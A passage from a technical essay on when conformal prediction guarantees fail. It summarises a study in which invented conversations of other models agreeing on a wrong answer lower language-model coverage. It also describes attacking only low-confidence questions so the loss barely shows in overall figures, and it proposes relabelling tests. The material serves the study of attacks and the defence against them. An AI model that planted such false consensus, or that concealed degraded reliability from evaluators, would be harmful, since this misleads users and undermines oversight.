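Coverage can also fail when neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) has changed. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. At test time, they added an invented conversation to each question in which other models all chose the same wrong answer, in messages such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

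Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In one of the three runs, the prediction sets lost 19.8% of the correct answers and gained 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. When the invented models disagreed with each other or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

Hu and Su define X as the question, so the attack changes the model's scores but not the questions or their correct answers. The proof of coverage assumes that one fixed function of X and Y computes every score. This assumption fails when the model receives different messages at test time than during calibration.

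Reweighting can't help here. The density of each question is the same before and after the attack, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change.

We could instead count the conversation as part of X. The scoring function is then fixed again and P(X) changes. The correct answer still depends only on the question, so this is covariate shift. Hu and Su note that reweighting would apply in principle, but that the attacker can change the conversation after the defender has estimated the weights. A simpler obstacle is that the calibration data contain no such conversations to reweight. Whether P(X) changes therefore depends on what we include in X, but P(Y|X) stays the same under either definition.

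The effect varied between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Confidence before the attack didn't predict how far coverage fell. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally confident when they answered alone, but the false messages reduced the average probability of the correct answer by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen.

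An attacker can also hide most of the loss of coverage by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. The attacker didn't need to know the correct answers to choose these questions.

Calibrating on questions with the same false messages restored coverage to 90%, but the sets grew from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. As with attacked images, this requires the defender to know in advance what the attack will look like.

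### Telling the causes apart

The size of the drop in coverage doesn't show whether P(Y|X) changed. Coverage fell by 63 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in an attack that almost certainly didn't change the labels, and by 16 points in the peer-pressure experiment, where the labels could not have changed. In the earlier example with two normal classes, an attack that left the input with no information about the label reduced coverage by only 29 points.

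The success or failure of a repair also doesn't show whether P(Y|X) has changed. Calibrating on data from the same attack restores coverage no matter which part of the joint distribution has changed. Reweighting can fail because P(Y|X) has changed, because the weights are inaccurate, or because they don't account for what changed.

To find out whether the labels changed, researchers could relabel the attacked test data:

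1. Attack the test inputs and record the prediction set for each one.
2. Show a random sample of the attacked inputs to several people who haven't seen the originals, and show the clean versions to other people.
3. Score the same sets twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels people gave the attacked inputs.

Suppose the prediction sets contain 27% of the original labels. If they also contain about 27% of the new labels, changed labels don't explain the loss of coverage. If they contain 80% of the new labels, the attack mostly changed what the inputs show, and the sets changed to match. If 3% of the labels changed, a sample of 1,000 images would be enough to estimate the difference between the two coverages with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

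Coverage can be similar for both kinds of label even if some labels changed, because gains and losses can cancel out. So researchers should also compare the labels directly, including how often people disagree about the clean and attacked versions of each image.

Neither Gendler and colleagues nor Qian and Xing report such a measurement. The human labels that Bartoldson and colleagues collected provide part of the necessary data. Computing prediction sets for the labeled images would give a first but incomplete comparison, because the labels cover only the images that their model got wrong.

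Relabelling would still miss a change like the one caused by the darkened corner pixel. To detect it, researchers could train a classifier on attacked images with their original labels and test it on other attacked images that people find ambiguous. If people split 60 to 40 on these images, and this split reflects the clean label probabilities, no classifier could predict the original labels correctly more than 60% of the time unless the attack had changed P(Y|X). An accuracy of 90% would therefore show that the attack had changed P(Y|X).

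Some guarantees don't require a choice of label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a conformal method to limit how often a system approves a prediction that an attack has changed. Calibration needs no labels because it compares the model's answer on the attacked input with its answer on the clean one. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the fastest version approved 56% of images, and its measured error rate was 2.3%. A user can infer that an approved answer probably hasn't changed, but not that it is correct. If an attack changes the true label and the model keeps its old answer, the method counts that as a success.
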